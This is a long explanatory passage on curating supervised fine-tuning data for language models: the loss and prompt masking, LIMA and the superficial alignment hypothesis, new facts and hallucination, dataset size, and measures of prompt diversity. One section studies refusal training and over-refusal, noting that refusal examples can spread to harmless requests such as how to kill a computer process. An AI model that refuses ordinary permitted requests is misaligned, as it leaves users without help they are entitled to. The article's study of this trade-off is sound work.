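# Curating supervised fine-tuning data: prompt diversity, refusal examples and reasoning traces

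## How a model learns from demonstrations

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, even when that text is a question to be answered. If the text asks for the capital of France, for example, the model might go on to ask for Germany's capital, because another question is a plausible continuation. This example comes from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of RLHF Book, an online textbook on the later stages of training.

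Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers collect example prompts, pair each one with the response they want, and train the model to reproduce those responses. Each pair is called a demonstration. When the aim is a model that follows instructions in general, rather than one that does a single job such as translation, the training is usually called instruction tuning. SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining. RLHF Book lists only practical differences, such as smaller batches and a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower, so how the model behaves after SFT depends heavily on the demonstrations.

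### One demonstration, as the model receives it

A model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so a short piece of code called a chat template converts the conversation into one. It labels each message with a role and puts special marker tokens around it. A typical sequence opens with a system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions (for example, to answer in the style of a pirate). Next come the user's message, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the target response, and a token that ends the turn. The model learns to produce this last token like any other, and the reply stops when it does. An exercise in RLHF Book lets students watch a base model with one billion parameters learn this format. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers concisely and stops.

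Many current demonstrations also contain a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The text template in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) puts the trace between an opening and a closing tag in the assistant's turn, followed by the answer. For a reply without reasoning, the template keeps both tags and puts nothing between them. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 5*, show two replies to the question "What is the sum of all primes below 20?" The direct reply lists the eight primes and gives 77. The reply with a trace first goes through the numbers one at a time (4 is 2 × 2, so not prime), keeping a running total, then closes the tag and gives 77. On harder problems, the trace can be thousands of tokens long.

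The training procedure treats a reasoning trace as part of the response. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics problems in Bangla, compares training on the answer alone with training on a trace followed by the answer, using the same problems and the same loss function. If a trace has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 20, about 98% of the tokens that count towards the loss belong to the trace.

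### The loss

Training adjusts the model's weights so as to lower a single number, the loss. For a prompt *P* and a response made of the tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(r_j \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

The loss is the mean negative log-probability of the response tokens, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss for a whole dataset as the sum over the response tokens in all examples, divided by the total number of those tokens, so a long response counts for more than a short one.

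Take a response of three tokens, to which the model currently gives these probabilities:

| Response token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The three values add up to 2.303, and their mean, the loss, is about 0.77. The second token contributes more than half of the total because the model gave it the lowest probability. A token with probability 1 would add nothing, and one with probability 0.01 would add 4.6.

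Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.15. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. On average, this model was as uncertain as if choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Perplexity is also useful before training. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* that data with low perplexity under the base model tended to bring larger gains.

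In the formula, each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens in the demonstration, not on what the model would have written in their place. During SFT the model therefore always continues from the demonstrator's text, whereas in use it continues from its own, including any mistakes. Some later training stages exist partly to close this gap.

### Why the prompt usually does not count

The training loss is summed over the response tokens only. Developers "mask" the prompt by setting the loss on its tokens to zero. The prompt stays in the input, and every response token still depends on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking: the model's job is to write responses, not to predict what users will ask, and a loss on prompt tokens wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

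*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) defines the mask as a factor that multiplies each token's term in the loss by 1 if the token belongs to an assistant turn and by 0 otherwise. Every assistant turn in a conversation therefore counts, whereas some developers count only the final one. If every turn counts, a poor early reply is a training target just as much as a good final one, which matters when checking the data.

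A weight of exactly zero on prompt tokens may not be best. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) gave prompt tokens a fractional weight and trained on data with short responses. Weights between 0.01 and 0.5 improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, while weights near 1 did better on benchmarks that called for long answers. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weight on the response too. They trained 525 models, one for each combination of five base models (one to eight billion parameters), three datasets and 35 pairs of weights. Averaged over five benchmarks, standard masking was not the best setting for any of the fifteen pairs of model and dataset. Full weight on both prompt and response, which amounts to continued pretraining, was best for only one.

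The best setting beat standard masking by 6.55% on average, but that figure overstates the advantage of the alternatives because the best of 35 settings was picked using the same benchmark scores. With that many settings, at least one will usually beat the baseline by chance. The gains were also very uneven, with six of the fifteen pairs improving by more than 10% and the other nine by less than 5%. Standard masking looks like a reasonable default, though weaker when responses are short.

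### What follows from imitation

The loss falls as the model assigns the demonstrated response a higher probability, whatever the quality of that response, so the model also learns features that nobody meant to teach.

Length is the easiest trait to measure among those a model learns from demonstrations. In *InstructReplay* (2026), three models that already followed instructions went through SFT on 9,600 pairs of factual questions and short answers. Afterwards, their median response fell from 190 words to 20 on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check were followed. Their solutions to mathematics problems shrank from 242 words to 42, and a request for a letter got a single sentence. Across 60 models trained this way, those whose responses shrank most also tended to lose most accuracy on IFEval (a rank correlation of 0.77). The correlation alone does not prove that shorter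 responses caused the loss, though a one-sentence letter is unlikely to have met the request.

Tone and identity carry over in the same way. Meta's developers prepared training data for *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model for consumer hardware, using text from their larger model Muse Spark. In this method, called distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's outputs. The developers removed every example that revealed the teacher's identity, since the student might otherwise have adopted it. Factual errors carry over too. If a demonstration contains a wrong date, the loss is lowest when the model gives that date with certainty.

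The model also gets no wrong answers to compare with the right one. SFT lowers the probability of alternatives only indirectly. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so raising the probability of the target token lowers that of the others. This holds for single tokens at a given point in a text, but it does not carry over to whole responses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed this in *ORPO*, using a dataset of dialogues in which every prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses, the rejected ones also became more probable, and at times were more probable than the preferred ones.

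This is probably because the two kinds of response are so similar. Both are replies in a dialogue, with much the same vocabulary and format, so training that raises the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. The experiment used a single model that is tiny by present standards. A larger one may separate good replies from bad ones better, but the loss still wouldn't help it do so.

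### SFT among the stages of training

Later training stages add the contrast between better and worse responses that demonstrations lack. Preference training uses pairs or rankings of such responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own outputs with a reward. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), imitation establishes form, and reinforcement then improves judgement.

The precedent for this order is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for the SFT stage. The contractors then ranked the resulting model's outputs, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output people would prefer. Finally, they used RL to train the SFT model to produce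 outputs that the reward model scored higher. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT accounted for a good part of the improvement. Labelers preferred the SFT models to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and preferred the RL models to both.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data. They made sixteen passes anyway because human ratings kept rising, so evidently a model can become a better assistant without its loss on demonstrations falling.

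Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in October 2026, still has the same skeleton, with more parts attached:

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Muse Glimmer (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | Pretraining on internet text | Pretraining on the token probabilities of a larger model, then two "mid-training" phases that add reasoning traces and tool use |
| SFT | About 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations; 16 passes | Synthetic and human-written data for reasoning, code, mathematics, general instructions and tool use; about one pass per dataset |
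| After SFT | Reward model from rankings on 33,000 prompts; RL on 31,000 prompts | On-policy distillation; RL with reward models, automatic checks and task success as signals |

In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores each token. The student is therefore trained to continue from its own partial outputs, including bad ones, which never happens in SFT. Meta's developers found that RL worked better when this stage came between SFT and RL.

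The base model that SFT starts from has also changed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family whose data and training stages are all public. Its developers deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training. Such a base model has already been trained on something like demonstrations before SFT, which makes it harder to tell what SFT itself taught. The developers made two variants from the same base, one that writes reasoning traces and one that answers directly. Each went through SFT, then preference training, then RL. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, everything after the base took about 9 of the 56 days of training.

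SFT and RL can alternate. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) began with a small round of SFT on curated reasoning traces, called a cold start, before RL. It then went through a second round of SFT, on the resulting model's best outputs, and another round of RL. Models now also write a large part of the demonstrations used to train other models. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation between two researchers who worked on Olmo 3, Nathan Lambert observes that openly documented recipes no longer use much human demonstration data.

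### Two rates for judging refusals

An assistant that imitates helpful responses will also help with harmful requests unless some stage of training teaches it not to. InstructGPT's developers encountered this problem. During training, they prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request could do harm, and postponed the design decisions that any other rule would require. In their final evaluations, however, they asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness.

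A direct remedy within SFT is to include refusal examples, which are demonstrations whose target response declines all or part of the request. Two rates measure how well this training works. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines. If a model answers 10 of 200 harmful requests and declines 30 of 300 harmless ones, its harmful compliance is 5% and its over-refusal is 10%. Neither rate is enough on its own, because a model that declines everything has zero harmful compliance and a model that answers everything has zero over-refusal.

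The loss treats a refusal like any other response. Training on a refusal makes its words more probable after that prompt, and nothing in the loss limits the effect to prompts that should be refused. Whether the model also refuses a harmless question, such as how to kill a computer process, depends on what else is in the data.

The curator of an SFT dataset therefore has to choose which prompts to include, because the model practices only on those. For each prompt, the curator also decides whether the target response should help or refuse, and whether to include written reasoning. The choice about reasoning affects both what the model can do and how much of its working an observer can read.

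## How many demonstrations are needed, and what they teach

OpenAI used about 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT. The following year, Zhou, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 in *LIMA* (2023) to test what they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, SFT and the stages after it) teaches it which format to use with users. On this view, SFT merely picks out the helpful reply from the many ways a base model could continue a prompt, so a small dataset should be enough.

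### The LIMA experiment

Three quarters of the examples came from the web: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the prompts widely but kept the responses in one style, that of a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, without any reinforcement learning.

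Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples.

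These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons with LIMA outright. The researchers also wrote 230 of the test prompts. The group that wrote them was separate from the group that wrote training prompts, but the researchers acknowledge a good deal of contact between the two.

When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of the responses stayed flat. But adding a missing format helped a great deal. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversation longer than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46. Such a large improvement from so few examples is hard to explain unless the base model could already more or less hold a conversation.

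### Base models without fine-tuning

If SFT adds so little, a good prompt might replace it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that describes the assistant's role and gives three example exchanges. OpenAI's models rated the responses to 1,000 test instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, while its official fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. The weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33 with the prompt and 4.47 after Meta's tuning.

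The result did not generalise well. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, the prompted base models scored slightly below the tuned ones, except for two models that Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn they did much worse, perhaps because the prompt contains no multi-turn examples. LIMA had the same weakness before 30 dialogues were added to its training data.

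Lin and colleagues also compared base and tuned models token by token. They let the tuned Llama-2-7B write a response, gave the base model the same text up to each position, and checked how the base model ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. On average, 77.7% of those tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic ("However", "Thank", words used in disclaimers and refusals), and the differences shrank as the response went on.

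This test somewhat favours the hypothesis, because at every position the base model continues text that the tuned model has begun. A few tokens near the start can determine whether the text becomes an answer or another question. A single wrong token can also spoil a mathematical solution, so two models can agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in ability. Lin and colleagues themselves thought that coding, mathematics and agent tasks might still need fine-tuning.

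### Style without ability

Human ratings were a poor guide to ability in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But scores on benchmarks of exam knowledge, factual questions and coding stayed flat or fell as the researchers added imitation data, though they rose with a larger base model. The models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and the raters missed the errors.

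The experiment partly supports the hypothesis, because broad imitation changed the models' style but not their knowledge. But it also weakens LIMA's main evidence, which came from the same kind of rating. Narrow imitation did work. After training on about 6,000 synthetic factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the models quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that type.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to these problems using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the less accurate LIMA model 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model 0.24%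 of the time.

They then varied the number of examples, up to 10,000, for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. The score *P* rose with the number of examples *D* as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/*b*). If *b* were 5, this factor would be about 1.15, and a model scoring 40% would need 32 times as much data to reach 80%. The value of *b* depends on the model and task, and the law has to break down before the score reaches 100%.

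Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to see what the extra examples taught. Formatting errors mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set.

Harada and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent advantage in accuracy for 20,000 examples over 1,000, and little gain from LIMA's data in particular. The two results are probably compatible, because more examples of one task do little for others. Raghavendra and colleagues tested each model on the task it was trained for, while Harada and colleagues tested every model on a dozen benchmarks, most of them unrelated to its training data.

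### Facts that are new to the model

SFT is a poor way to add facts, and trying can make the model less accurate on facts it already gets right. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, to answer factual questions from memory. They first sorted the facts by how reliably the base model answered questions about them. They tested each question with ten different prompts, recording the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right, and "unknown" if no answer was ever right.

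The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. The table shows the percentage of test questions that models answered correctly after training on only one category of fact.

| Facts in the training data | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts only, after 50 passes |
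|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

None of the test questions appeared in the training data. The model that memorised unknown facts therefore started giving wrong answers about other things, including facts that the base model had reliably known. Across datasets with different mixtures, a linear equation predicted accuracy well:

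$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the examples are unknown, the equation gives 40.6% when the model has learned all the known ones and no unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything.

Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm, and removing them did not reduce accuracy. Fifty passes is far more than the one or two common today, so the damage in ordinary instruction tuning is probably smaller, unless the same unfamiliar facts recur in many demonstrations.

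*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises later work on the mechanism. After learning new facts, a model assigns a higher probability to the new answers even in irrelevant contexts. Models also respond to unfamiliar questions the way their training examples did, so if those examples gave confident answers, the model will probably guess confidently.

SFT can still add some knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B about news events that happened after its pretraining, and the model used this knowledge better if it had first undergone SFT on multi-step questions.

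### Why current datasets are so much larger

Open datasets today are about a thousand to forty thousand times the size of LIMA's. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports 939,000 examples for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and more than 40 million for the post-training data of NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses 9.01 million. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 2.1 million for the Olmo 3 model that answers directly, but that model was trained on more in total, because Ettinger and colleagues started its SFT from the reasoning model, which had already been through SFT.

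The number of demonstrations needed depends on which of three goals they serve. Eliciting a format takes the fewest, somewhere between a few dozen and a few thousand.

Covering many tasks takes more demonstrations, because each task has its own formats and conventions. Olmo 3's examples include 302,406 from real chats, 227,579 of tool use, 186,345 of Python programming and 136,833 of instructions with precise constraints. Much of a large collection may be redundant. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a pool of 5.8 million examples and selected those most similar to samples of seven target tasks. A model trained on 326,000 of them averaged 50.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 50.9 for a model trained on the full pool, and models trained on selections of over a million did better than both. The right number for broad coverage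 was therefore far below the full pool but far above 1,000.

Even ordinary chat quality may not level off as early as LIMA's experiment suggests. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100,000 to a million synthetic instructions, and the model's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose throughout that range. *LIMA* drew all the data for its scaling test from Stack Exchange and attributed the plateau to adding examples without adding variety.

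The third goal is teaching a skill, where adding examples keeps helping for longest. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an agent that fixes software problems solved 6.2% of them before SFT and 57.8% after training on 60,000 examples, with gains flattening beyond 48,000. Some of the early improvement probably came from learning the format, since an agent that cannot issue commands correctly cannot solve any problems. Format is a much less plausible explanation for gains that continue into the tens of thousands of examples. Demonstrations of such skills are also long. In *Rufus-Air*, mathematics and coding-agent examples make up 18.8% of the dataset but 49.1% of the training tokens.

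More data can also have drawbacks. *EvoLM* (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50,000 to 400,000 examples. Performance on tasks like those in the data rose steadily, but performance on other tasks did not always improve and sometimes fell. The gain from later RL also shrank as the SFT set grew. For mathematical reasoning traces, however, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that larger SFT sets led to higher final scores after RL.

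### The hypothesis restated

The superficial alignment hypothesis is still a dominant view of SFT, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Part of the trouble in testing it is that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no agreed definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that one can estimate. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

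$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

*P* is a program that can use the model, and *C* is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score. The length includes the compressed size of any prompt, training examples or weight changes the program needs, which puts all three on one scale. The hypothesis is then that many otherwise complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

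For some tasks the programs are very short. The pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a checkpoint from before mid-training, so the demonstrations that developers add during mid-training cannot explain the result.

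The ability was harder to reach in smaller models. The three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its best GSM8K score. After its developers' post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made almost no difference to its score. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach a high score that pretraining has already made possible. Part of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included the benchmarks' training sets.

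The new definition also addresses some criticisms. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) had counted as superficial only what a model gains from changes to its final layer. Those changes were enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but they fell short on mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that such changes produce long programs with low accuracy, so their failure does not show that a model lacks the ability. Their definition also allows for the finding that scores keep rising with more data, because it includes the target score. A short program may reach 78% on a task where 95% would take far more information.

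The main limitation for a curator is that a short program does not imply that a small dataset would have produced it. Some of the programs contain a compact change to the weights that came from training on a full dataset, and the program's length counts only the change, not the dataset.

A weaker version of the hypothesis holds. Pretraining supplies most of the factual knowledge and much of the skill, and fine-tuning on a small dataset can bring out a format and often reach a large part of the achievable score. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model to learn from documents in its prompt. The first 1,000 examples raised the score from 13.7 to 20.2, and the remaining 8,625 raised it to 22.8. The stronger claims, that fine-tuning teaches only style and that about a thousand examples exhaust its benefits, are false for mathematics, coding and agent tasks.

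## Diversity of prompts

Zhou and colleagues attributed LIMA's plateau to adding examples without adding variety, but prompts can vary in several ways. Two requests to summarise a news story, one about football and one about an election, share a task but differ in topic. "Summarise this" and "What's the gist?" differ only in wording. Prompts also differ in difficulty, language and number of turns. A dataset can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. LIMA, for example, covered many topics but at first contained only single-turn exchanges.

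### Measuring diversity

The simplest measures of prompt diversity count words or tokens. The type-token ratio, for example, is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total. Such counts miss most of what a curator cares about, because a hundred prompts about cooking can use as large a vocabulary as a hundred prompts on many topics.

Most other measures start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings, and each cluster serves as a rough topic. If *p*ₖ is the share of prompts in cluster *k*, the entropy of the dataset is

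$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A set of 100 prompts spread evenly over four topics has an entropy of 2 bits. If 85 prompts are on one topic and 5 are on each of the others, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. Counting topics gives 4 for both sets, but raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of topics, which is 4 for the even set and about 1.8 for the uneven one.

Entropy depends on how finely the algorithm divides the prompts into clusters, and it ignores variety within each cluster. The Vendi score needs no clusters. *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a 2026 survey, defines it as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, a table of how similar each prompt is to every other. If prompts on the same topic were identical and prompts on different topics had nothing in common, the eigenvalues (scaled to sum to one) would be the topic shares, and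 the score would again be 4 and 1.8. Real prompts fall between these extremes, so the score also reflects differences within a topic.

Other measures compare a dataset with the larger pool it came from. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, use the facility location function. For a selected set *A* and a pool *V*, it is

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{sim}(a, v)$$

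A selection's score is the sum of each pool prompt's similarity to the closest selected prompt. Suppose the pool is the even set of 100, with 25 prompts on each of four topics, and similarity is 1 between a prompt and itself, 0.9 between two prompts on the same topic and 0.1 across topics. Four prompts on the same topic score 4 + 21 × 0.9 + 75 × 0.1 = 30.4, while one prompt on each topic gives a score of 4 + 96 × 0.9 = 90.4. In the lopsided pool, a single prompt on the main topic would score 78.1 because most of the pool is close to it.

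Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measure coverage by comparing cluster shares. With *P* for the shares in the full data, *Q* for those in the subset and *M* for the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The divergence between a subset and the full data is zero when both have the same topic proportions. Entropy and this measure of coverage can rank datasets in opposite orders. For example, a random sample from a large pool split 85/5/5/5 across four topics has an entropy of about 0.85 bits and a divergence near zero. A sample with equal numbers from each topic has the full 2 bits of entropy but a divergence of 0.28. Which sample is better depends on whether users' requests will resemble the pool.

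A language model can also label prompts directly. For *#InsTag* (2023), Lu, Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT tag the intentions behind each query in a collection of open datasets, without giving it a fixed list of tags. This produced over 100,000 distinct tags, many of them variants of one another, such as "request for information" and "information request". The researchers dropped tags used fewer than 20 times and merged variants, which left about 6,600. They define a dataset's diversity as the share of all tags that occur in it, and its complexity as the average number of tags per query. GPT-4 judged the tags correct for 96.1% of a sample of queries.

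### The string-rewriting experiments

To test whether diversity itself helps, a researcher has to vary the number of distinct instructions and hold everything else constant. That is difficult with ordinary prompts because nobody can say exactly when two of them contain the same instruction. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) uses an artificial task where the count is exact. Each prompt contains a rule, which serves as the instruction, and a string of lowercase letters, which serves as the input. The model has to apply the rule to its leftmost match in the string. Under the rule *aa → bac*, for example, *caaba* becomes *cbacba*.

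The researchers trained small, six-layer GPT-2 models from scratch. Every training set had a million examples, divided evenly among its rules. Each rule therefore had 10,000 strings in a set with 100 rules, but only 100 strings in a set with 10,000 rules. The researchers then tested the models on 100,000 examples whose rules had not appeared in training.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply unseen rules, however many examples they had of each. Accuracy jumped at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always learned to apply unseen ones, even with only a handful of examples per rule. A likely reason is that a model can learn a small number of rules one by one, but can fit a large number more easily by learning the general procedure.

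In a harder version, some rules did not match their string, and the model had to return the string unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged. Models began to make replacements under unseen rules when trained on about 400 rules. Varying the share of non-matching examples between 10% and 50% made little difference.

Real datasets contain far more examples of some tasks than of others, so the researchers also distributed the million examples unevenly. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once a few rules took up most of the data, probably because too few of the other rules appeared often enough to have an effect. With 10,000 rules or more, the imbalance did little harm.

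Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were all of one kind. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), an expanded account of the work, restricted the rules to strings with repeated letters (*aaabbbccc*), repeated patterns (*abcabc*) or mirrored patterns (*abccbaabc*). Models trained on strongly patterned rules of a single kind never learned to apply less patterned ones, and combining repeated letters with repeated patterns did not help. Models trained on all three kinds failed with 500 rules but reached high accuracy with 5,000.

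Varying the training strings also helped. When every training string contained the target sequence exactly once, a model trained on 1,000 rules scored 41% on test strings that contained it between 1 and 20 times. The score rose to 94% when the training strings contained it 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times.

These experiments are good causal evidence because the amount of data stayed fixed and every target response was correct by construction. They show that more examples of familiar instructions cannot always replace new instructions, and that a dataset with many instructions of one type may still be too narrow.

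However, the threshold of 400 is of no use to someone building an assistant. The GPT-2 models had no pretraining, so they had to learn what a rule was from the training examples alone. A pretrained base model can follow many instructions when given a short prompt, as Lin and colleagues showed with URIAL. Natural instructions also overlap. Practice in summarising articles probably helps with summarising emails, so it is unclear whether the two count as one rule or two.

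Zhang and colleagues ran a more realistic test by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on a task it could not already do. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters through the alphabet. With 40,000 training examples and few distinct instructions, it learned only to copy sentences that needed no change. With more instructions, it also learned to make the replacement. The result fits the earlier ones, though the task is still artificial.

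### From rewriting rules to code

In *ONLY-IF* (2024), the same three researchers gave Mistral-7B algebraic rules, such as *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*), and expressions to apply them to. With the total fixed at 50,000 examples, a model trained on more distinct rules did better on rules it had not seen.

They also fine-tuned the code model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, replacing some of the programming examples with general requests from Alpaca. The table shows the average score on four programming benchmarks, two of which are stricter versions of the other two.

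| Programming examples | General examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 |
| 75,000 | 0 | 66.4 |

A mixture of 20,000 examples, 10% general and the rest programming, did better than 20,000 programming examples alone. It also did slightly better than nearly four times as many programming examples, with a difference of three problems on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. The gain over the 20,000 programming examples was larger, and a second code model showed a similar gain. Zhang and colleagues think the general data improved the model's understanding of what a problem description requires. With 5,000 general examples, almost all the benefit disappeared.

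### Topics, tags and tokens in ordinary prompts

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of diversity on real prompts by drawing sets of 6,000 examples from a pool of about 306,000. They kept the average number of tags per example at about 5 and varied the share of all tags that each set covered. After they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each set, MT-Bench scores rose with coverage but hardly changed between 50% and 90%. A random sample already covered 71.9% of the tags, so in a pool this mixed, careful selection for diversity could improve little on random selection except at the highest levels of coverage.

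In *From Macro to Micro* (2025, later published at AAAI 2026), Li, Li and colleagues compared six ways of controlling diversity. They took 117,000 prompts from Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and LIMA and replaced the original responses with new ones from a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, which removed much of the difference in quality between the sources. They then built sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples, controlling the number of topic clusters, tags or tokens in either the prompts or the responses.

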